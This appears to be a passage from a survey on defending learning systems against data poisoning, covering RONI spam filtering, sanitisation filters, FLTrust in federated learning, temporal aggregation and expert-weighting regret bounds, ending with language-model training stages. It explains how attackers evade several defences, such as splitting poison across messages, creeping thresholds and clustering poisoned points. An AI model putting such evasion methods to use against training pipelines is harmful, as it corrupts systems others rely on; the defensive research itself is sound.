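Experts can contribute knowledge in a form other than examples. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that they could restrict what the model may learn, for instance by giving a reasonable first guess for its parameters and penalising large departures from it. The learner then minimises

(total loss on the training data) + λ·J(f),

where J(f) measures how complex or implausible the model f is, and λ sets how much that counts. A larger λ leaves an attacker less room to steer the model through the data, but honest data lose influence by the same mechanism. Barreno and colleagues described this defence as speculative and did not test it.

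An operator with no vetted data can also use different parts of the data to check each other. Suppose a server has recorded 300,000 requests over 300 hours. The operator trains a separate small anomaly detector on each hour, runs every request through all 300 detectors and deletes the requests that most of them reject. If an intrusion took place within a single hour, the detector trained on that hour may accept it, but the other 299 will reject it. The operator then trains the final detector on the remaining requests.

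This replaces the assumption that the first set is mostly benign with the assumption that each attack is absent from most of the hours. The new assumption is often easier to justify, because many attacks are brief. It can hold even when there is a lot of malicious traffic, if all of it arrives in one afternoon.

A patient attacker can break this defense with very little data. Sending one similar request in each of 151 hours, just over six days, reaches a majority of the detectors with only 0.05% of the traffic. Whether one request per hour is enough depends on the detectors. A single request barely changes a detector that averages 1,000 requests, unless the request is extreme, but it is enough to teach the attack to a detector that accepts every byte sequence it has ever seen.

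Voting also removes rare legitimate events. A monthly backup may appear in only one or two of the 300 hours, so most detectors reject it, and the final detector then raises an alarm at every backup. Longer slices would include more of these events, but the operator would have fewer votes, and each slice would be more likely to contain an attack. If an intruder was active throughout the recording, every slice contains the intrusion, and the detectors will classify it as normal.

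## Using vetted data to test what arrives later

A trusted reference set is a vetted set that the operator keeps fixed and uses to judge later data. It can be small, but the operator must be able to use it in every later round to identify new data that would do harm.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is a defence that the Berkeley group developed for SpamBayes. Since a correct label does not make a dictionary message harmless, RONI ignores what a message looks like and measures what happens to a filter that trains on it. In the version that Barreno and colleagues tested, the procedure is as follows:

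1. Start with about 1,000 vetted messages, half of them spam, and set aside 50 at random as a calibration set.
2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets. Each pair has 100 training messages and 100 different quiz messages.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training messages alone and another on the same messages plus the candidate.
4. Let both filters classify the quiz messages. Record how the candidate changes the number of spam messages and of legitimate messages that the filter gets right, and average each change over the three pairs.
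5. Do the same with every calibration message, to learn how much a harmless message normally changes the results.
6. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes lies more than three standard deviations below the median change for the calibration messages.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list the attacker used. Each message changed the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the median. When attack messages containing every possible word made up 1% of the training data, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail with RONI and 4.6% without it.

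The test is so sensitive partly because the training sets are small. Under the SpamBayes scoring formula, a single spam message raises the score of a word that is new to the filter from a neutral 0.5 to 0.75, which counts as evidence of spam. Most words are missing from a training set of only 100 messages, so adding one dictionary message does obvious damage to the filter.

The defence also changes the filter when nobody is attacking. In a test on 1,000 ordinary messages, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate mail and 3.1% of the spam. Nelson reports that a filter trained on all 1,000 messages correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail (his table gives 97%) and 80% of spam. After RONI removed its rejects, the filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam. The improvement on spam came almost entirely from messages the filter had previously labelled "unsure". Nelson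 suspects that some ordinary emails resemble attack messages and harm the filter's training more than they help it.

RONI did much worse against the focused attack, which targets one particular message. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. In the second case, 21% of the target messages got through as legitimate mail, whereas none did without RONI. An attacker can make up for losing a quarter of the messages by sending a third more.

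Barreno and colleagues think focused attacks are harder to detect because of what the quiz contains. A dictionary message damages the classification of almost any mail, so the damage shows up in any quiz. But a focused message damages the classification of one future email. The quiz may contain nothing similar to that email, and a reference set can reveal only harm that affects its own examples.

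### Passing the test one message at a time

RONI judges each candidate separately, which leaves an opening for an attacker who spreads the harm over many messages. The three quiz sets together contain at most 300 messages. A candidate that doesn't change how any of them is classified has a measured impact of zero, no matter how many similar candidates follow it. If 1,000 candidates each lower the filter's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points and the effects add up, the total loss is 50 points, even though RONI would measure no impact from any single candidate. A larger quiz would measure smaller effects, but honest messages also differ in their effects, and the rejection threshold has to allow for that.

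Splitting the dictionary over 20 emails, which Nelson suggested as a way around length limits, could serve this purpose too. Each email would affect only a twentieth of the words and would probably do much less measurable damage.

An operator could instead test a whole day's mail as one batch so that small effects add up, but the test would not show which messages were responsible. If the operator rejected the entire batch, an attacker who put some poison in every batch could stop the filter from learning anything new.

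Messages that RONI accepts join the training set. If the operator draws the next calibration and quiz sets from that larger set, accepted poison helps set the next standard. Suppose the effects of harmless messages follow a bell curve around zero, and take their standard deviation as the unit, so that the first threshold is −3. The attacker sends messages with an effect of about −3, and these make up 10% of the next calibration set. They increase the spread of the calibration results, which lowers the threshold to about −4.1. Messages at the new limit lower it to −4.8 in the following round, and it settles near −7.3. If the attacker's share of the calibration set is more than about 13%, the threshold never settles.

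The calculation is idealised, but the mechanism is the same as in the Boiling Frog attack. Drawing every calibration and quiz set from the original 1,000 vetted messages would prevent it, but RONI would then compare all future mail with those early messages. Barreno and colleagues saw a similar risk. A user may correctly label a new type of spam, and RONI may reject it because it looks unlike earlier spam and more like some legitimate mail.

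RONI is also slow. In their unoptimised experiments, it increased training time about a hundredfold because the system had to train several extra filters for every message. They say that whether the protection is worth the extra time depends on the operator's resources and how likely an attack is.

### Outlier filters fitted on clean and on contaminated data

A cheaper test checks only whether a new point looks unusual. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a learner that removes outliers and then trains a support vector machine, here a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes. They combined two rules for removing points:

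- **Sphere:** remove a point if it is too far from the centre of the class that its label names.
- **Slab:** measure that distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes, since this is the direction in which the classes differ.

Both rules depend on where the centres come from. A fixed filter uses the true centres, which an attacker can't move. Steinhardt and colleagues call this filter an "oracle" because nobody knows the true centres exactly, but an operator with enough vetted data can estimate them. A data-dependent filter calculates the centres from all the training data, including the poisoned examples.

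For fixed filters, Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to limit the damage from every possible attack at once, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Let there be n clean points, and let the attacker add εn points anywhere inside the region F that the filter allows. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If the model doesn't overfit, its average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
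2. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned points can only make the total larger.
3. The learner chooses the model with the smallest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. That total is therefore no larger than the total for any other model θ.
4. For a given θ, the worst the attacker can do is to put all εn points at the allowed position where θ has the highest loss.

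The learner's average loss under any attack is therefore, to a good approximation, at most

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (highest loss of θ anywhere in F),

and this holds for every θ. To certify the defence, it is enough to find one model that fits the clean data well and does not do too badly on any point that the filter lets through.

The search for this model alternates between finding the worst allowed point for the current θ and adjusting θ to reduce the loss there. The worst points it finds also form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound permits, the bound is tight. The argument requires a convex loss function, which rules out most neural networks, and a filter that removes little useful clean data.

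The fixed filter protected two image datasets well, one of handwritten ones and sevens and the other of dog and fish photographs. Even when the attacker added 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, none of the attacks raised the test error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%.

The filter fitted on contaminated data failed at the same level of poisoning. Test error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. The attack points shifted the average of their class, which rotated the slab and made points far on the wrong side of the true centre look normal. Even this filter protected both datasets when there were no more than five poisoned points per 100 clean ones.

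But a clean filter was not enough for text. In a test on 25,000 IMDB film reviews, the classifier had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Poison amounting to 3% of the clean data raised its error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the classification, and the centres of the two classes lie close together, so the attacker has plenty of room inside the region the filter allows. Vetted data can stop an attacker from moving the filter, but they do not shrink that region.

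In a follow-up, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five kinds of filter, all fitted on contaminated data. Besides the sphere and the slab, these removed points that a first model fitted badly, points outside the main patterns of variation, and points far from their five nearest neighbours. With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried had got past these filters, since their designers had mostly not taken defences into account. (The two results for film reviews come from different attacks as well as different filters, so the gap between 23% and 29% does not measure the value of a clean filter.)

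The attacks relied on coordinating the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can place all the poison at only two positions without losing any effect against a two-class support vector machine. In the film review data, 3% poison is 750 points. If hundreds of them share a position, each has five neighbours at distance zero and looks normal to a nearest-neighbour filter. To get past the less sensitive filters, the attacker calculates the most damaging positions within the region those filters allow.

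A filter that measured distances only to vetted points would not mistake a cluster of poisoned points for normal data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert might also notice something odd about the points, but they were concerned with datasets too large for people to inspect. Barreno and colleagues had proposed in 2006 that penalising complex models more heavily could serve as a defence. Koh and colleagues found that this can make a learner more vulnerable, because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points without changing how it treats the rest of the data.

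### A trusted set for every round of federated learning

In federated learning, devices send the central server only model updates, not their data, so the server cannot filter training examples. An attacker who controls a device can send any update. Some servers compare the updates with one another, for instance by taking the median of each model parameter, but this defense can fail if many devices cooperate in an attack.

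Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, the root set. Usually it has just 100 examples, which the operator's employees can produce or label by hand. In every round, the server does the following:

1. It sends the current model to the devices, or clients, and each client i returns an update gᵢ.
2. It trains the same model on the root set and gets its own update, g₀.
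3. It gives each client a trust score, sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
5. It changes the model by the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five sets of images and one of smartphone sensor data. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, attacks raised the error of plain averaging on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 16% to as much as 90%. Using the median instead of the average gave errors of up to 82%. FLTrust had an error of 18% without an attack and at most 20% with one, even when the attacker knew every client's update and designed the attack for FLTrust. It withstood such attacks with 40% to 60% of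 clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

The root set is far too small to replace the clients' data. On one version of the handwritten digits dataset, a model trained on the root set alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The server also leaves its own update out of the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with full trust, the error under the attack designed for FLTrust rose to 94%. The server therefore relies on the clients for most of what the model learns and uses the vetted data only to decide which clients to trust.

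This arrangement is better suited to repeated attacks than self-filtered retraining is. An attack may shift the model, but the next reference update is computed from the same clean examples, so it tends to push the model back where the shift affects those examples and corrects little elsewhere. A client whose update has a cosine of 0.5 with g₀ still gets half the maximum score, even though the component at right angles to g₀ is about 87% of the rescaled update's length. These components differ among honest clients and partly cancel out, but malicious clients can all choose the same one.

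The root set also has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root set from a single class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a share of 10% is balanced. At 40%, the error under the strongest attack was 27%, and at 60% it was 68%. At 80%, the error was 90% even without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that the root set and the clients' data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the guarantee holds for any number of malicious clients, and the remaining error shrinks as the root set grows.

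*XFED* (2026), which introduces an attack by malicious clients that do not coordinate, confirms this sensitivity. A more biased root set made FLTrust less accurate when there was no attack and more vulnerable when there was one. With a representative root set, however, FLTrust coped with all the attacks on model updates in that study.

Flipped labels can be harder to catch than direct tampering with updates. A malicious client that trains normally on mislabelled data produces an update that looks plausible and resembles those of other clients doing the same. *FoggyTrust* (2026) extends FLTrust by scoring clients in groups of ten instead of all 100 together. This helped against direct tampering but not against flipped labels on two of the image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, because a few malicious clients with high scores are enough to outweigh the honest ones in a group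 of ten. However, the original FLTrust, which scores all clients together, did well against flipped labels in tests by Cao and colleagues.

A vetted first training set can supply the root set with almost no extra work. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a system whose provider trains the first model on clean data and then keeps 1,000 of those images, 100 from each of ten classes. In every later round, the server uses these images to score the clients' updates. If every client scores zero, the server applies its own update instead.

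### When most of the data are untrusted

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied mathematically how much a few verified examples can add when attackers supply most of the data. In their "semi-verified model", the learner receives n points, of which only a fraction α are genuine and the rest can be anything. It also receives k points verified to come from the genuine source.

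Without the verified points, no method can reliably find the right answer when α, the fraction of genuine data, is one half or less. If half the data are genuine, the attacker can make the other half a shifted copy, and the learner cannot tell from the data which half is real. But the learner can often produce a short list of roughly 1/α answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. With 10% genuine data, the list has about ten entries. This is possible because fake data that resemble the genuine data cannot bias an answer much, and fake data that look very different form their own clusters.

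The verified points are then needed only to pick the right answer from the list. For a list of m answers, a number of points proportional to log m is enough, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of points. If the answers are possible averages and two of them lie ten standard deviations apart, a single verified point will nearly always lie closer to the right one. This is because, along the line joining the two, a genuine point typically deviates from its true average by one standard deviation, even if the data have thousands of features.

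The best answer on the list is still only approximate. For an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that its distance from the truth is at most a constant times

σ √(log(2/α)/α),

where σ bounds the standard deviation in any direction. For α = 10%, this is about 5.5σ times the constant. An operator could also ignore the untrusted data and average the k verified points, which gives an error of about σ√(d/k) for data with d features. With ten verified points, that is about 32σ for 10,000 features but only σ for ten features. Unless the constant is large, the untrusted data are a great help in the first case. In the second, the operator would do better without them.

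For some prediction problems, a single verified point is enough to choose a good model, because the untrusted data have already narrowed the possibilities to a small region. However, Charikar and colleagues note that their general bound is too loose to be useful in one standard example of linear classification. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the large errors of earlier semi-verified learners to inaccurate lists, and it studies how to make the lists more accurate. The best way to combine a small verified sample with a large untrusted one was still an open question.

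In the repeated game, the verified points must represent the source's current data. If genuine traffic has changed since experts checked the points, an attacker can send data that imitate the old traffic. The list will then contain one answer for the old traffic and one for the current traffic, and testing them against the outdated points will select the wrong one.

### Using the date of each data point

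Other defences rely on when data arrived and need no expert to inspect them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can often add as many examples as they like, for instance by opening more accounts, but usually cannot give an example a false date. A poisoned example created in June will carry a date in June or later. They therefore measure an attack by time:

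- **Earliness** is how long before the end of data collection the attack began.
- **Duration** is the time between the first and the last poisoned example.

Attackers keep some control over dates, because they can choose when to submit something and may be able to block a genuine example and submit it again later. Under this assumption, they cannot affect anything dated before the attack began. The date also has to belong to the content itself, not to a web address whose content may have changed since.

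Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier on each period's data, such as a month's, and lets the latest k classifiers vote on every prediction. With monthly classifiers, an attack that began τ months ago can have influenced at most τ of them, however many examples the attacker added. A prediction is safe from any such attack when its label would still win even if those τ classifiers all voted for the same other label, whichever it was. The operator can check this for each prediction by counting votes.

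A long enough attack can overturn even a unanimous vote of 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data. After 11 months, the attacker controls at most 11 votes and loses to the other 13. After 12 months the vote may be tied, and after 13 the attacker can win. Training each classifier on several months of data makes short attacks more powerful, because one poisoned month then influences several classifiers. If each uses three months, an attack lasting τ months can affect τ + 2 of them.

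The experiment used 191,939 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers had to sort into 41 categories. Every month, the system trained a new classifier, and the latest classifiers voted on the next month's headlines. With 24 voters, each trained on one month, a sizeable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier. The same was true of attacks that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months, whenever they took place. The data were clean and these limits were calculated from the votes, so they apply to any attack that fits the assumptions about dates.

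Older data reduced accuracy slightly overall but changed it a lot in some categories. A classifier trained on the latest month got 59% of world news headlines right, while one trained on the latest 12 months got only 26%. For travel, where the subject matter changes less, accuracy rose from 52% to 62% with the additional data. More voters give better protection against poisoning, but the oldest may classify current events poorly.

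Like the vote among hourly detectors, temporal aggregation works well against huge but brief attacks but poorly against prolonged ones. A campaign that lasts two years can influence all 24 classifiers. A vetted first set does not change this unless the operator keeps using it, because the clean data stop affecting the vote once 24 newer classifiers have replaced those trained at the start.

### Stale and updated reference sets

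An attacker cannot alter a fixed reference set, but the set can become outdated. RONI may then reject new kinds of legitimate mail, and FLTrust may give less weight to clients whose data are more current than the server's. The safe state that Kloft and Laskov's detector returns to after an attack can become outdated too. An outdated reference is also easier to exploit, because an attacker who knows which recent kinds of data it lacks can concentrate on those, as the focused attack does with messages unlike any in the quiz.

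Repeated attacks make it easier to learn which changes the fixed test misses, because after each round the attacker may be able to see whether earlier poison had any effect. Keeping the reference set secret slows this down, but by Kerckhoffs's principle the operator should not rely on that secrecy.

If the operator instead updates the reference with data that the system has accepted, poisoned data that passed one test helps determine the next test. This is why the RONI threshold in the earlier calculation moves further in each round. FLTrust's server cannot update its reference this way because it has no access to the clients' data, so it has to collect new root examples itself.

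Combining an old reference set with a newer one does not remove the difficulty. If new data must pass both tests, the old set still blocks legitimate changes. If passing either test is enough, an attacker who has poisoned the newer set can get bad data past that test. The operator could use each set to test only the kinds of data it covers, but then any kind of data missing from the old set would be tested against the newer set alone.

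As a partial compromise, the operator can hold accepted data for, say, six months before adding any to the reference set. The reference set then lags at least six months behind, but poison also takes at least that long to reach it. Wang and Feizi suggest that longer attacks give detection methods more data to work with, and the delay gives the operator time to use those methods. If nobody recognises the poison during those six months, it still enters the reference set.

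## Combining several predictors and continuing expert review

An operator with an old vetted model and a newer, retrained one can run both and shift trust towards whichever is right more often. Nelson proposes this as a version of the iterated game, and Barreno and colleagues describe the same game in a 2010 paper. This version has a mathematical guarantee that holds however much of the training data the attacker controls, provided that someone keeps supplying correct labels.

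### The prediction game

The game has T rounds and E predictors. The literature calls the predictors "experts", although they are normally programs. Each round goes like this:

1. The defender sets the weight of each predictor, based on its past results.
2. The attacker, who knows everything that happened in earlier rounds, chooses the distribution from which the next input and its label will come.
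3. Each predictor makes a prediction for the input, and the defender combines them into one.
4. The defender learns the true label, works out how wrong each predictor was and adjusts the weights.

Nelson assumes nothing about how the predictors work or how good they are. They can use different features and training methods, and the attacker may control what some of them predict. No method can guarantee a low error, since every predictor might be wrong. Nelson therefore measures the defender by regret, the defender's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

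He sees two advantages for the defender. An attack has to work against the whole set of predictors, and when an attack succeeds, the operator can add a new predictor designed to resist it.

Following the predictor with the best record so far does not work. Suppose an attacker can fool only one of eight predictors in each of 10,000 rounds. If the attacker always fools the current leader, the defender is wrong in every round, although each predictor is wrong in only 1,250.

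### Exponential weights

A better method is to average the predictions and reduce each predictor's weight gradually as its losses add up. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, analyse the standard version. Let each prediction be a number between 0 (benign) and 1 (harmful), and let the loss be its distance from the true label. All weights start at 1. After every round, the defender multiplies each predictor's weight by

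e^(−η · loss),

where η is a learning rate fixed in advance. The combined prediction is the weighted average.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at E:

1. If the best predictor has a total loss of L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*). The sum of the weights is at least as large.
2. In a round where the combination has loss ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. The combination can therefore do badly only if the predictors that carry most of the weight do badly too, and they then lose much of it.
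3. After T rounds with a total loss of L, the sum is at most E · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
4. Since the lower limit from step 1 cannot exceed this upper limit, L − L* ≤ (ln E)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln E / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln E / 2).

With T = 10,000 and E = 8, η is about 0.041 and the limit is about 102 units of loss, or 0.010 a round. The attacker who always fools the leader can therefore cause a total loss of at most 1,352 instead of 10,000. Using 100 predictors would raise the limit only to 152. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no other method can improve on this formula in general.

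The theorem requires that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the defender know T in advance, and that the loss function be convex in the prediction, so that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. If the defender doesn't know T, they can lower η as the game goes on. For this method, Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a limit of √(T ln E), which is 144 in the example.

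A filter that must either block or deliver a message cannot output 0.6, and right-or-wrong losses are not convex. An attacker who can work out the filter's decision in advance can make it wrong every time. The remedy is to block the message with probability 0.6. The attacker may know the algorithm and all the weights, but must choose the message before the random draw. The limit of 102 then applies to the expected loss. Chance can make the actual regret higher, but it is at most 254 with 99% probability.

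Even 102 extra errors may be too many for a good detector. If the best predictor makes only 50 errors in 10,000 rounds, the formula allows the combination to make three times as many. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a tighter limit of √(2L* ln E) + ln E, or about 16 extra errors in this case, for a defender who knows the best predictor's error count L* in advance and sets η to match. But a limit on the total doesn't restrict which inputs the errors fall on, and an attacker who wants one particular message let through or blocked needs only an error on that message.

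### A frozen predictor trained on vetted data

The theorem has a useful consequence for vetted initial data that neither Nelson nor Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi draw. Suppose one of the eight predictors is trained only on the vetted set and then frozen, so an attacker can't poison it later. Since the theorem holds for every predictor, the combination's total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most 102 more than the frozen predictor's, even if an attacker completely corrupts the other seven.

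If the frozen predictor is wrong 2% of the time, the combination's average loss is at most about 3%. Unlike the ceiling for Kloft and Laskov's detector, this limit does not depend on the attacker's share of the data. The vetted set only has to be good enough to train one decent predictor, and it doesn't have to outweigh later data.

Drift weakens the protection because the limit rises with the frozen predictor's own error. If that error climbs steadily from 2% to 30% over the 10,000 rounds, it averages 16%, and the guarantee only limits the combination's average error to 17%. The other predictors may well do better, but then the protection no longer comes from the vetted data. The frozen predictor also never changes, so an attacker has plenty of time to look for inputs it misjudges.

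Drift also lets a retrained predictor accumulate a lower loss than a frozen one, and an attacker can later exploit that advantage. Suppose a retrained detector's total loss is 200 units lower than the frozen detector's because it followed the changing traffic. The attacker then finishes poisoning it, after which it is wrong about every attack while the frozen detector is right. With η = 0.041, the combination continues to favour the poisoned detector until it has made another 200 errors. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits only the total loss, so early gains can offset later losses.

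An operator can limit this credit by resetting all the weights at regular intervals. With a reset every 1,000 rounds, and η chosen for that length, the combination loses at most about 32 units more than the best predictor in each block. Over ten blocks, this limit adds up to 322 units, about three times the original limit. In return, the combination is compared with the best predictor for each block, which may be the frozen one during an attack and a retrained one at other times.

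The operator can also have experts vet new data from time to time and freeze another predictor trained on that data. Since the limit grows slowly with the number of predictors, there is little reason to discard the older ones.

### The cost of true labels

The defender can shift weight towards the right predictor only after learning which predictor was right. In Nelson's game, the defender learns the true label after every round, which amounts to continuous vetting. The web server in Kloft and Laskov's experiments received 10,000 requests in less than 17 hours. A person who took 30 seconds to judge each request would need 83 hours to review them all.

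For the loss used here, each false label can add up to two units to the true regret, because it can count against a predictor that was right and in favour of one that was wrong. If 50 of the 10,000 labels are false, the guaranteed limit on regret rises from 102 to 202.

The defender can manage with fewer labels. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse a version in which the defender has a budget of about m labels and decides at random, with probability m/T in each round, whether to ask for one. Only these rounds change the weights, and each counts T/m times as much to make up for the rounds without a label. The expected regret is then at most

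T √(2 ln E / m).

The bound on expected regret per round depends only on the number of labels and predictors, not on the number of rounds. With eight predictors, it is 0.064 for 1,000 labels and 0.020 for 10,000. The rounds that experts check must be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew which ones they would check could do all the damage in the others.

However, these limits apply to the expected value. With 1,000 labels, the limit that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove for 99% of cases is 0.63 a round, which is almost useless. False labels also do more harm when labels are scarce. If experts check a tenth of the rounds, each of their mistakes moves the weights as much as ten would under full labelling.

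Under easier conditions, the defender may need far fewer labels than in the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) tested a method that adjusts its probability of asking for a label over time. In simulations with no attacker, 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, the method asked for a small fraction of the labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw them all.

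Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured how much a limited amount of expert labelling helps a malware detector. They used 1.1 million programs that people had submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Without human reviewers, their detector caught 72% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. With 80 accurate reviews a day, covering about one program in 15, it caught 89%.

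That is strong evidence that a small amount of continuing review can keep a detector current, but weaker evidence that it can protect against poisoning. The malware changed over time, and its writers were surely trying to avoid detection, but nobody was deliberately corrupting this detector's training data. Miller and colleagues also specify that the 80 reviews are accurate, and some poison, such as dictionary spam, can mislead a learner even when it is labelled correctly.

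They also found that the labels available when a file first appears are less reliable than those available months later, because antivirus products often fail to recognise new malware at first. Researchers who train a detector on the later labels overestimate its performance, in this case by almost 20 percentage points. Nelson's game has the same weakness in practice, because it assumes that the defender learns the true label before the next round begins. If the true label arrives only months later, a poisoned predictor can keep its weight until then.

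### When all the predictors fail together

Low regret means that the combination does about as well as its best predictor, but even the best predictor may be useless. For example, eight spam filters that train on the same mail and score words separately will probably all fail under the same dictionary attack. Nelson's argument that the attacker must defeat a whole set of predictors therefore depends on how different the predictors are.

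In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) tested a set of three classifiers at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The classifiers had to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews while an attacker replaced the characters that most influenced the classifiers' decisions. One classifier trained only on clean reviews, and the other two also trained on reviews with one or two replaced characters.

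The learner chose which classifier to use by playing a repeated game against a model of the attacker. The learner gradually estimated how often each strength of attack occurred, then weighed each classifier's accuracy against the cost of using it. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

| Characters replaced | Clean training | Trained on one replacement | Trained on two replacements | Chosen through the game |
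|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| One | 86.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Two | 77.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Three | 68.1 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 72.2 |

None of the three classifiers had trained on reviews with three replaced characters, and all of them did poorly on those reviews. Choosing between the classifiers could not make up for that. Always using the one trained on two replacements would have been slightly more accurate in every row.

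The benefit was lower cost, because the learner often used a cheaper classifier. *Adversarial Online Learning* (Collins and Dasgupta, 2020), which summarizes the whole project, reports that classification costs fell by 30–40% with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy claim is roughly true for the easier attacks in the table but less so for the hardest.

These attacks targeted finished classifiers that did not retrain during the game, so the experiments did not test poisoning. In the main test, the attacker also used a fixed mix of reviews, 98% of which had the same number of replacements. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that a real attacker might use "low and slow strategies" to mislead the learner, and they suggest regret-based methods as a next step.

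### An attacker who reacts to the defender

Regret has a more basic limitation when the attacker adapts. It compares the combination with each predictor on the data that actually arrived, but an attacker who faced a different defender would have sent different data. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning, because it relies on an impossible situation in which the defender makes different choices but the attacker still responds to the original ones.

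They propose a different measure, policy regret. Let xₜ be the defender's choice in round t, and let the loss cₜ depend on all the choices so far. For a fixed alternative y, ordinary regret adds up

cₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − cₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

while policy regret adds up

cₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − cₜ(y, …, y, y).

In the second formula, the defender would have chosen y from the start, and the attacker would have reacted to that. The two measures are the same if the attacker ignores what the defender does.

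An example from their paper shows how much ordinary regret and policy regret can differ. Suppose the defender picks one of eight predictors at random in the first round. If it is predictor A, the attacker makes every predictor fail in all later rounds. Otherwise the attacker does nothing. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, since all the predictors do equally well or equally badly. But a defender who had always used predictor B would have lost nothing, whereas the random choice has a one in eight chance of causing failure in every later round. Over 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is about 1,250.

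Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive attacker. A learner can have low ordinary regret and still perform badly if it provokes attacks that harm all the alternatives just as much. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that in some games, a learner that does well on one kind of regret must do badly on the other.

A positive result is possible if the losses depend only on the defender's current choice and the m choices before it. The defender then keeps each choice for a batch of rounds and learns only from the batch's average loss. Reactions to the previous choice can affect the first m rounds of a batch, but losses in the remaining rounds depend only on the current choice. With eight options and m = 1, the main term of the limit is about 0.45 per round after 10,000 rounds and about 0.10 after a million. These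 figures are for a learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose, whereas Nelson's defender sees more. Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could reduce these limits.

Retraining makes such a short memory unlikely. If the predictors learn from the messages the combination accepts, the combination's decision about one message can affect every later model, even after that message has left the training data.

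The guarantee for the frozen vetted predictor has the same limitation. The combination can't do much worse than the frozen predictor did on the traffic that arrived, but an operator using the frozen predictor alone would have faced different attacks. Poisoning would have been pointless, and the attacker would probably have focused on finding inputs that the frozen predictor misjudges.

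## Language models retrained on web text and user feedback

An intrusion detector usually learns first from vetted data and then from unvetted data. Developers of large language models almost reverse this order. They train first on by far their largest dataset, which is mostly public web text that software filters but nobody reads in full, and later on examples that people write or check.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example prompts with good answers. In preference training, it learns which answers human raters prefer. Some methods first train a reward model to imitate the raters, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Others, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the raters'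 comparisons. Later, the developer trains another model on newer data.

| Stage | Data | Who checks the data | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web text | Mostly software | The weights |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good answers | The people who write or select them, often outside contractors | The weights |
| Preference training | Ratings and comparisons of answers | Raters or users supply them, and checks vary | The weights, and the ratings if the developer keeps them |
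| The next model | Newer web text, old text, ratings, answers from earlier models | As in the rows above | Text, ratings and answers, even if the new weights start from scratch |

Each row is a round of the iterated game, with its own data source and check. Within one model, poison passes from round to round through the weights, as in continual learning. Between models, it can also pass through stored data.

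### Software filters in place of readers

A common rule of thumb is that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that is 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 6,500 working years to read them.

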